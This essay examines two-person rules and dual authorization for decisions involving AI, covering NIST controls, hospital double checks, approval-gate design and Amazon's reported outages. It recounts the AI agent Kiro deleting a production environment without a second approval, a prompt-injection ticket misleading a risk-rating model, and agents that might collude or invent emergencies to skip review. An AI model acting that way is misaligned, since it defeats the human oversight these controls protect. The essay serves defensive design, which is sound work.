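# Two-person rules and dual authorization in decisions made with AI

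## What two-person rules are for and where AI enters them

Some banks require two officials to sign any large cashier's check, however senior either of them is. This is a two-person rule, which allows an act only if two authorized people take part. Nuclear forces apply such rules to weapons, hospitals to dangerous drugs, and software operators to commands that could destroy data. The aim is to keep one person from causing harm alone, whether by error or malice. In many of these cases, AI systems now advise the people who approve, propose actions themselves, and sometimes do the approving, so whoever runs a two-person rule has to decide what an AI may do under it.

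Missile crews made the two-person rule famous, but *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it back at least to the 1850s. At that time, the South-Eastern Railway Company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and it arranged the keys so that nobody on the train could open a safe.

### Four forms of the rule

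Security people also call the rule two-person control or two-person integrity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as a way of guarding material in which at least two authorized people watch and control it at all times, and each can detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. Most cases that involve AI concern a decision instead, and the second person usually approves an act.

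Dual authorization is a two-person rule built into a system, which will not execute a command until two authorized people have approved it. A hurried employee therefore cannot skip the second approval, as they could if the rule were only a written procedure.

Banks have their own form of the two-person rule, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. One person, the maker, enters a transaction, and a different person, the checker, releases it. The two have different jobs, unlike the two officials who sign the same check.

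The independent double check comes from medicine and is the most demanding of the four. The second person verifies everything from the original source before seeing or hearing the first person's result. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives chemotherapy as its example. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order before comparing the answer with the syringe. ISMP contrasts this with a colleague who holds up a syringe and a vial, says it is 5 units of insulin and asks for a check. This is a primed check, because the first person has shared information that may sway the checker. The two are easy to confuse in practice, and in a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a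 double check.

### The standard control, AC-3(2)

The usual reference for dual authorization in American computer security is control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. It requires an organization to "enforce dual authorization" for whichever privileged commands (those that ordinary users have no right to run) or other actions the organization chooses to list. NIST explains that such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute" and that their purpose is to reduce insider threats.

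So the organization has to choose which acts need two people. The rest of the NIST catalogue offers some guidance. It has separate dual authorization controls for changing system components, deleting backups, wiping storage media and protecting audit records. Several of these acts are hard to undo, and tampering with audit records can also hide who did what.

In its discussion of AC-3(2), NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty of approval to reduce the risk of collusion. Two people who always approve each other's requests have time to learn whether the other would go along with a fraud, and a fraud that depends on a particular partner fails when someone else is on duty. A drawback NIST does not discuss is that rotation requires more trained approvers than a fixed pair does, because everyone in the rota must know enough to judge the request.

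NIST also asks organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. If a valve must close within a minute, looking for a second approver could do more damage than one person's wrong decision. Under an earlier wording, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, organizations were not to require dual authorization in such cases. Now they are asked to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of one person acting alone. They can also provide a logged emergency override that lets one person act when waiting for a second would cause harm. NIST's control for overrides, AC-3(10), limits them to conditions and roles that the organization has defined and requires an audit. Even the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) makes an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten personnel or a weapon's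 security.

### Malice and mistakes

Pedersen quotes a US government definition that uses the cashier's check as its example, and complains that the definition doesn't say what the two signatures are supposed to protect. They could protect against a dishonest official who writes a check to an accomplice, or an honest one who types an extra zero.

Computer scientists have treated both mistakes and insider malice as reasons for the rule since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure systems. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the passage in which they recommend locks that need two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Deception falls somewhere between a mistake and malice, since the person who approves is honest but is acting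 on someone else's lie.

A two-person rule protects against malice only if the two people will not collude. They can share every document and work side by side, which probably helps because each can watch what the other does. Catching mistakes requires each person to check the facts separately, and working side by side makes that harder. Old friends may be very good at catching each other's mistakes but a poor safeguard against a theft that tempts them both. If the two are instead strangers from rival departments, they are unlikely to steal together, but they will both approve the wrong payment if they read the amount from the same faulty spreadsheet.

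A little arithmetic shows how much separate looks matter. The chance that a mistake gets through both people is

P(first person errs) × P(second person misses it, given that the first erred).

Suppose a pharmacist prepares one dose in 100 wrongly, and a nurse who checks from scratch misses one such error in 20. One dose in 2,000 reaches a patient with the error. If the nurse has already heard the pharmacist's answer and misses half of the errors, one dose in 200 does, ten times as many, although the record shows two signatures in both cases. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's failure makes the other's more likely.

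Two people's checks can be dependent even when they never speak. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip, but the same label can mislead both people.

Inattention defeats the protection against malice as well as against error, because a dishonest maker doesn't need a partner if the checker approves without looking. Having a second person can also encourage inattention. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort because they know someone else shares the task, and ISMP lists the belief that a colleague will catch any mistake among the reasons double checks fail.

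### When a second approval counts

If a second approval is to serve both purposes, four conditions have to hold.

The second authorization must come from a different person. A lock or a computer system recognizes only a key or an account, and one person can get hold of two. The railway's safes failed this way in 1855, when one man could open both locks even though they worked as intended. According to Pedersen, a career criminal obtained a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the company and made an impression of the other himself, from a key in an unlocked cupboard at Folkestone.

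The second person must know enough to judge whether the action is correct. AC-3(2) requires only "authorized" individuals, which may be adequate against a lone thief. For changes to a system, NIST calls for two qualified people who can tell whether the proposed change correctly implements what was approved, and it makes both accountable for the result. The US Air Force similarly requires each member of a two-person team to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

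The approver also needs access to the original facts. In the chemotherapy example, these are the prescriber's order and the patient's details. For a payment, they would be the invoice and the supplier's bank details from a source that the maker did not provide. An approver who sees only the maker's summary can check little more than whether it is consistent with itself. Access to the original facts is the main protection against deception, since an approver can detect a lie in the request only by looking outside it.

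Finally, the approver must be free to refuse. ISMP describes checkers who hold back questions out of deference to authority, and others who sense an error but let a colleague talk them out of it. Force removes that freedom completely, as in the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast. Pedersen recounts that gangs threatened the families of two officials who held vault keys, and the robbers left with £26.5 million. Requiring two people makes coercion harder, because criminals have to find and control both, but it can still happen.

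An approval that fails one of these conditions can look the same in the log as a sound one. Some organizations therefore plant harmless errors, called seeded errors, to measure how often checkers catch them.

### AI agents, approval gates and the four roles

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. An engineer might give one access to a company's servers and ask it to free some disk space, and the agent might decide to delete an old database. Operators who want to supervise such actions add an approval gate, which stops the agent until its proposed action is approved. The software around the agent holds back the delete command, shows it to the engineer and runs it only if the engineer clicks to approve it. This resembles maker-checker, with the agent as maker. But only one person has considered the deletion, because the engineer's original request did not mention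 the database. If the company requires two people to approve deleting a database, the engineer's click does not satisfy the rule.

NIST's guidance suggests that an AI agent's approval belongs to whoever runs the agent. Its text on access control refers to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent fits the second description best. In its rule on identification, NIST tells organizations to link each such process to the user it acts for. Dual authorization calls for two individuals, so on this reading, an employee who submits a request and has her own agent approve it would have approved it twice by herself. This is an inference from general wording that NIST did not write with today's agents in mind.

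A two-person rule can also protect an AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending advanced models against the most capable states. It applies AC-3(2) to operations on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy. At least one of the two approvers must belong to the most heavily vetted grade of staff. The draft also classes misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, although this version contains no measures specific to them. On that view, a model might collude with others, as an employee might.

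An AI can have four roles under a two-person rule, and each has its supporters:

- The AI can be the enforcer, which blocks an act until two authorized people have approved it. Supporters want a rule that nobody can skip by being busy, senior or persuasive.
- It can be an adviser without a vote, which examines the request and reports problems while the two approvals still come from people. Those who favor this want the machine's help in finding errors without giving it any authority.
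- It can be absent. People who would keep AI out want two human judgments that no machine has shaped, and two humans who answer for them.
- It can be the second approver, meaning whoever or whatever gives the second of the two required approvals. The hope here is for a checker that is always available and does not get tired, in place of a second human who may barely look.

One system can fill several of these roles at once. A payment system might act as maker, adviser and enforcer by reading an invoice and filling in the transfer form, warning that the account number is new, and withholding the money until two employees approve. If it misread the amount on the invoice, both employees see the wrong figure on their screen. They may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without checking other evidence. Because the system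 warned them about the account number but not the amount, they could easily assume the amount is right. Two honest people, both free to refuse, would then have approved the payment without opening the invoice.

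## The case for AI systems that enforce the rule

The main reason to let a machine enforce a two-person rule is that people don't reliably follow it on their own. An engineer fixing a broken website at two in the morning knows that company policy requires a colleague's review, but also that the colleague is asleep and the change is probably harmless. It usually is harmless, so the engineer learns that skipping the review has no consequences. If the software won't run the command without two valid approvals, the engineer has to wake someone to get the second one.

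Professionals skip checks that are much quicker than a second approval when nothing enforces them. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared drug rounds on two similar surgical wards of a British hospital. Nurses checked patients' identity only 74% of the time on the ward without bar-code scanners, and more often on the ward with them. Two wards can't settle much, but if nurses skip a check that takes seconds, people may also skip a second approval that can take hours.

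AI adds to the pressure, because agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. In an interview for *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), security consultant Lukasz Olejnik warned that coding assistants may disrupt the systems companies use to write, check and deploy code. Managers can make this worse by measuring the wrong thing. A memo to Amazon's engineers, made public in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says the company had sometimes measured AI use, or the number of code changes and reviews, instead of long-term results. The memo calls such metrics deeply flawed but says they correlate well with results for now. If a manager counts reviews, a reviewer who approves after a glance scores the same as one who reads every line.

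### Amazon's outages in December 2025 and March 2026

Amazon has had two public disputes about outages in which its AI tools played some part. In each case, journalists reported that a change had reached live systems without the approval it should have had.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times account of the first outage, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an AI agent called Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

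Amazon answered in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of permissions attached to an account) had the wrong settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. AWS nevertheless added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that serve customers.

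Several employees told the Financial Times that another tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage in the same period. One of them, a senior employee, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second event at AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than their tone suggests. A role with excessive permissions could explain how an engineer's agent deleted an environment without anyone else agreeing to it. Amazon is also right that a person with the same role could have typed the same command. But this supports enforcement, because a gate that requires two approvals stops the command whether a person or an agent issues it. Kiro's default request for authorization would not have been enough, because the developer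 using the agent can approve it alone. Nobody can know whether a reviewer would have refused. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary repair for some systems, and a busy colleague might have approved it.

The March 2026 outages were far larger. Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV gives figures from internal documents that Business Insider reported on. On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI tool Q was part of the trigger. An outage on March 5 led to another 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, the cause was a production change that someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

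The March 5 outage is the better argument for enforcement, even though the reports do not attribute it to AI. Amazon had an approval process, but someone reportedly deployed a change without going through it.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees the infrastructure of Amazon's store, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that Amazon classes as Tier-1 because they can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that applies the company's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Each change needed three people, including the engineer who wrote it, and Roytburg reports that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October.

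Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. The company denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and told Rogelberg that, contrary to a Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. However, Fortune (2026) notes that both CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting at which managers were to discuss it. The public record doesn't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment.

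Amazon's denial does not contradict the reports of the reset. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes both, and describes the extra reviews as applying to critical changes on the listed systems, whether or not an AI was involved. That seems the right design because a rule that covered only AI-assisted changes would depend on engineers to declare them, since an engineer who copies an AI's suggestion by hand leaves no sign of it in the code.

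The wiki incident is harder for supporters of enforcement, because a second reviewer who asked the same AI tool or opened the same outdated page would probably have approved the change too. A system that enforces the rule can require two approvals, but it can't ensure that the reviewers reach their decisions independently.

### What an enforcing gate has to check

In the earlier example, an engineer's agent tries to free disk space by deleting an old database. Suppose the database is called orders-2019 and company policy requires two people to agree to any deletion. The gate can easily count two approvals, but it also has to establish who is asking, who is approving and exactly what they approved. It has to do this just before the command runs, because much can change after people approve.

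Enforcing the rule starts with identifying the agent. If the agent logs in with the engineer's credentials, the approval gate cannot distinguish the two, and the agent can do everything the engineer can, as the Financial Times reported of AWS. Nobody can then set a stricter limit for the agent, or tell from the log which of them issued a command. So the agent needs its own account, with fewer permissions, and a record linking the account to the engineer who set the task.

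That record also lets the gate check whether the requester and the approvers are different people. The gate has to match every account to a person before it counts, so that an agent and its engineer count as one. Maker-checker would then require one other person, and the rule that Amazon reportedly set for its Tier-1 systems would require two others.

An approver may also have an agent that can click buttons in the approver's browser. A gate can guard against this by requiring something that software cannot supply, such as a touch on a physical security key. The requesting agent must also have no access to the approval channel. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents, describes one way to set this up. The workflow pauses and issues a token to a separate approval application, where a reviewer decides. The application then sends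 the token back with the decision. The application holds the credentials for that last step because an agent that held them could approve its own request.

The approval must cover exactly the action that runs. Permission to delete the database orders-2019 should not extend to every database whose name begins with "orders". The usual technique is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text that changes if any character of the text changes. When the approvers agree, the gate stores the fingerprint of the full command, including its target and settings. It later computes the fingerprint of the command it is about to run, and blocks the command if the two fingerprints differ. European payment law similarly ties an approval to a specific amount and payee.

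Requests and approvals must also have time limits. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to other reviewers or to management and, if there is still no answer, defaulting to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. Once given, an approval should remain valid only briefly, and the agent should be able to use it only once. If two people approve the deletion on Monday and the agent stalls until Friday, an analyst may have started using the database in between.

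Finally, any later change has to cancel the approval. If the agent revises its command, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approvers start again. Changes to the target are harder to catch because the command stays the same. The database might have been empty when the two people looked at it and full an hour later, but the command would still read "delete orders-2019". Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To catch it, the gate can store facts about the target with the approval, such as when anyone last wrote to the database, and check them again before it allows the deletion.

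AWS also calls for a log of each reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. An auditor could use the log to discover that two people always approve each other's requests within five seconds.

### Why fixed rules decide which actions need approval

Even an approval gate with perfect checks can't stop a deletion that never reaches it. Something must first decide which of an AI agent's actions need approval, and a language model seems a natural choice because it can read the context and judge how risky an action is.

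AWS advises against giving a model the final decision because the model would be exposed to the same untrusted content as the request it is judging. For example, the agent might be freeing disk space in response to a support ticket in which an attacker has written that orders-2019 is a test database and that deleting it is routine cleanup. A model that reads the ticket may rate the deletion as low-risk, and then nobody would be asked to approve it. A fixed rule that sends all deletions to reviewers doesn't depend on the ticket, so the attacker's text can't prevent the review.

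AWS therefore lets deterministic rules decide, because they always give the same answer to the same input. The rules can consider the action, what it affects, and signals such as the time of day, how often similar requests arrive and whether anything unusual has happened recently. A model's opinion can be an extra input if a deterministic layer rechecks it. One sensible arrangement would let the model make the requirement stricter but never looser, so that an attacker who fooled the model could cause some unnecessary reviews but could not avoid a necessary one. Treadwell's plans for Amazon's store also combined the two, with investment in "both deterministic and agentic safeguards".

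The best version of AI enforcement therefore relies on very little AI. A developer can train or instruct a model not to act without two approvals, and it would be odd not to, but the guarantee comes from ordinary software that the model cannot alter. In December 2026, Josh Epstein of Coder, which sells tools for running coding agents, argued similarly that companies' reviews are falling behind the agents and that governance must therefore sit in a layer agents can't touch (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*). Epstein has a product to sell, but AWS's point about untrusted content supports the same conclusion.

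Fixed rules catch only the cases their writers thought of. Some infrastructure tools carry out an "update" by deleting the old version and building a new one, so a rule that checks for the word "delete" would let the update through. It is safer to remove the permission to delete from the agent's account and have the gate grant it for one approved action at a time. Then an unapproved command that involves a deletion fails, whatever it is called.

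The AWS baseline is also looser than a two-person rule. Agents may read data freely, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, but AWS lets each company decide whether that means one reviewer or several. A company could follow the guidance and still let one person approve deleting a database. Deciding which actions need two people is separate from deciding how to enforce the rule.

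### Dual authorization for AI model weights

The strictest enforcement proposed for AI companies is the SL5 draft's dual authorization for operations on a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion, who could recruit or threaten an employee. One reason the draft gives for dual authorization is that private companies can vet their staff only so far, so they should not depend on any one person's loyalty.

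It names two technical methods. One is a multi-party authorization workflow, a gate of the kind described above, in which software counts the approvals. The other is split knowledge, in which each approver holds part of a cryptographic key and no part works alone. The difference matters when the thief is an insider. An administrator with enough access might reconfigure a workflow to accept one approval. If the weights are encrypted and the key is split between two people, there is no such setting to change, and the file stays unreadable until both take part. The key is vulnerable after that, while all of it is in a machine's memory.

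Besides approvals, Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in the secure areas that house the network. They also call for physical limits on bandwidth, which are meant to keep the weights from leaving even if every other measure fails. The draft is mainly for laboratories that are close to automating their own research, where models would write and run many of the experiments. Those experiments would run in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the weights. Code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run next to the weights. An agent could therefore propose a great deal but would have no direct access to them. The design is for 2028 or 2029, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

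### Bar-code scanning, a long-running test in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience with machines that check each act before it happens. In bar-code medication administration, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the system compares both with the electronic record to verify the patient, drug, dose, time and route. The nurse also scans a staff badge to record who gave the drug. Only one person takes part, so this is not a two-person rule, but it shows what happens when a machine enforces a check that people used to do from memory.

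Such a machine is well suited to the bedside because there is little there to stop an error from reaching the patient. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites estimates that 34% of harmful drug events in hospitals arise when someone administers the drug, and that staff catch fewer than 2% of these before they finish administering it. The paper also cites an evaluation of scanning combined with an electronic record, in which non-timing errors fell by 41%, potential adverse drug events fell by 51%, and transcription errors disappeared.

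For every 100 errors staff made before scanning was introduced, they still made 59 afterward. That is a large benefit for a check that takes seconds, and Barakat and Franklin found that scanning did not seem to lengthen the drug round. But it falls far short of the guarantee that the word "enforcement" suggests. Other hospitals also may not see the same benefit. The protocol for a new British study, *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, points out that most of the favorable evidence comes from the United States and that little is known about how scanning achieves its effect.

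Some of the shortfall may come from workarounds, where staff get the job done without following the procedure. If a wristband is too creased to scan, for example, a nurse might scan a spare copy kept at the desk. The system then records the right patient without checking who is in the bed. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) observed that hospitals often don't use these systems as intended, and set out to measure whether workarounds are associated with medication errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on the same project, which followed drug rounds in four of the eight Dutch hospitals that had such systems when the researchers planned it.

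Workarounds occur in many wards. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, found 46 studies that gave examples, many of them involving bar-code systems and other technology. Researchers have examined causes including time pressure and equipment or supplies that fail. In one study, nurses did not check identification bands because it took too long. In another, they avoided reporting errors by redefining what an error was.

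A company that installs an approval gate should expect its engineers to find similar workarounds. A colleague's security key left in a desk drawer is the equivalent of the spare wristband. It lets one person supply both approvals, and the log still looks correct. Finding out why people share keys will help more than a rule against sharing them, and often the reason will be that the second approver takes too long to answer.

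### Lockout, misconfiguration and habitual override

An approval check that nobody can speed up is dangerous when there is good reason to hurry. AWS's usual fallback is to block the operation, which is safe for a deletion but prolongs an outage if the blocked operation is the repair that would end it.

The first reply is to have more people available. If each of n approvers can be reached in time with probability p, and their absences are unrelated, the chance of finding at least two is

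1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose each approver answers a call at night 70% of the time. If there are two approvers, both answer 49% of the time, while if there are five, at least two answer about 97% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the larger group's availability, because one network failure can cut off all five at once.

Companies can also require two people for new changes but let one person stop an agent or return a system to its last working version, since these actions usually do less harm. Other urgent cases can go through the emergency override, which is logged and audited. Only people should be able to use it. An agent that could declare an emergency could bypass any approval step, and an agent instructed to finish a task might well come to treat a slow reviewer as an emergency.

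Misconfiguration is a harder objection to answer, and Amazon says it caused the December incident. Changes like the one involved normally required a second approval, according to the Financial Times, but an account with the wrong permissions made the change without one. Software that enforces the rule follows its settings even when they are wrong, and people may take less care once they believe it protects them.

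Several precautions reduce this risk. A gate can block every action that its rules don't mention, so that a forgotten entry leads to a complaint from an engineer rather than a deleted database. The company can require two people to change the gate's rules, since otherwise one administrator can remove the protection for everyone. It can also test the gate by regularly attempting forbidden actions from an ordinary account. These precautions don't prevent every mistake in the settings, but they make mistakes easier to find than lapses in a written procedure. Anyone can try a forbidden command and see whether it runs, whereas a company can't test on demand whether people follow a procedure when they are tired.

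Approving can also become a habit. AWS warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer must approve them all, the reviewer has 18 seconds for each. If only four need approval, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each. Reviewers may also have less attention to give than before. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers in which time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after they adopted AI tools.

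Reviewers who tire of repeated requests will want to approve a class of actions in advance. AWS accepts advance approval for routine work if each standing approval covers one specific command or resource and someone can audit and revoke it. It rules out blanket approvals for every future action of a given type, which would remove human oversight from all of them. High-risk actions should either not qualify for standing approval or need confirming again at set intervals.

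These measures give reviewers time to look at a request, but the gate still can't detect whether they have looked. AWS's remedy is to show them the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences along with the command. Reviewers need this context, but if they read the agent's argument for deleting orders-2019 before they examine the database themselves, their check is primed. The gate will accept two primed checks just as it would accept two independent ones.

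## The case for AI advice without a vote

To check a payment properly, an approver may need to open the invoice, find the contract, look up the supplier's bank details and compare them with earlier payments. That might take ten minutes, and an approver with forty payments waiting is likely to skip some of it. An AI adviser can fetch these records in seconds. It can also point out that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file, and remind the second approver the day before a payment is due that it still needs approval. Two employees then make the decision and are accountable for it. Because the AI has no vote, someone who fools it still has to get past two people, and its mistakes do no damage unless both people accept them.

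This kind of help seems to work, at least for one reviewer at a time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which courts enter against defendants who don't respond to a lawsuit. The task resembles an approval, since the reviewer must confirm that a file meets several requirements. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than both unaided reviewers and the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes, but on some files they accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided reviewers had reached the right answer.

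People may also ignore good advice more often than they fall for bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human quiz teams received answers from AI systems. These answers misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the teams had initially been right, and teams missed 3.9% of the chances to correct themselves with the AI's help.

The reminder is the safest thing an adviser can offer, because it gives no opinion on whether the payment is correct. Everything else an adviser produces affects where the approver looks.

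### How different kinds of advice direct attention

Approvers who are given a summary read it instead of the document. If the adviser reduces a twelve-page contract to four lines and leaves out the clause that makes payment conditional on delivery, nothing on the screen prompts the approver to look for it. People also judge AI-written text by the wrong features. In the quiz experiment, they tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, but whether the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently was a better sign that it was right.

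A recommendation gives the approver a verdict before they have begun their own review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was not real, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice, but they do show that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions.

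Recommendations may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment by French and Italian researchers in which the share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. That willingness matters because an approver who doesn't know whether a payment is correct should withhold approval.

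A warning is narrower than a recommendation because it draws attention to one detail, such as a changed account number. This helps if that detail is the problem, but is a distraction if the problem is elsewhere. Warnings with a precise number may influence people more. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* argues that a figure such as "AI content: 87%" can anchor a teacher's opinion of an essay before the teacher has read it closely, even if the teacher knows that detection tools make mistakes.

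A ranking determines which cases get attention. Suppose the adviser sorts 200 payments by risk, and the two approvers study the top 20 and approve the rest without reading them. A fraudulent payment ranked 150th then gets both approvals unread. Approvers can spot a bad summary if they read the contract, but a bad ranking gives them no reason to open the file.

Better AI may not solve this. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended. When advice is reliable, people get less practice at catching errors and have less reason to look for them.

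### Whether two readers of the same advice still check twice

The main objection to AI advice under a two-person rule is that both people may rely on the same faulty output, as in the earlier examples of the misread invoice and Amazon's outdated wiki. People are poor at allowing for this kind of overlap. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which people read chest X-rays with AI help. They treated the AI's opinion and their own as separate pieces of evidence, although both came from the same image. An approver could make this mistake twice, first by counting the AI's view and then by counting the view of a colleague who had relied on it. Agreement can also persuade people of a wrong answer. The quiz teams each had two AI advisers, and when both gave the same wrong answer, the share of initially correct teams that they misled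 rose from 1.7% to more than 10%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on pairs in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* in 2000, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The researchers put 144 students through a simple flight simulation, 48 alone and 96 in two-person crews. Participants had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do. The researchers explained that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

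The aid failed to announce six events, and missing one of these counted as an omission error. It also gave six wrong instructions, and following one counted as a commission error. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six events.

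The experiment also tested three kinds of training. Explaining the two types of error to participants significantly reduced commission errors, to 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

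These crews did not work under a two-person rule, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and didn't need the co-pilot's agreement. The co-pilot was also busy with a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. An approver with the power to refuse might be more alert. The participants were also students with no career at stake, but Skitka reports that automation bias appeared among professional pilots too in a companion study, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

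Another weakness is that the researchers did not measure how much each crew member monitored the instruments, so they couldn't tell whether crew members relaxed because they had a partner. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey set out to measure this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They had 36 participants supervise a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task, while others believed they shared it with a partner at the next workstation. A partition separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk.

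Participants who worked alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked about 85 each. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly better than one person alone. The pair carried out about 169 checks, roughly 50% more than a solo operator, but covered only 11% more diagnoses. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured checking effort, not missed failures.

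In the two experiments reported in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system that sometimes failed, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks than solo participants and found 25% fewer failures. Even their combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than a single person. So the drop in effort is avoidable, at least in a laboratory, if people expect someone to look at their individual results.

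People can rely on a machine as they would on a human partner. Gizmodo describes a later experiment, also by Cymek and colleagues, in which people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already checked the boards. An approver with both an AI adviser and a human colleague therefore has two others to rely on, and nobody seems to have measured the combined effect.

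No one appears to have repeated the pair experiments with modern AI in 2025 or 2026 either. The closest recent work, *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* by He, Li and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence against the objection. The researchers taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans and randomly varied whether they had AI help during training, during later practice, in both or in neither. Novices who used the same AI during practice made errors that were less alike than those of novices who had no AI. An index of how often people in the same group made the same errors was 47.15 without AI, 25.70 with AI during practice and 21.24 with AI in both phases.

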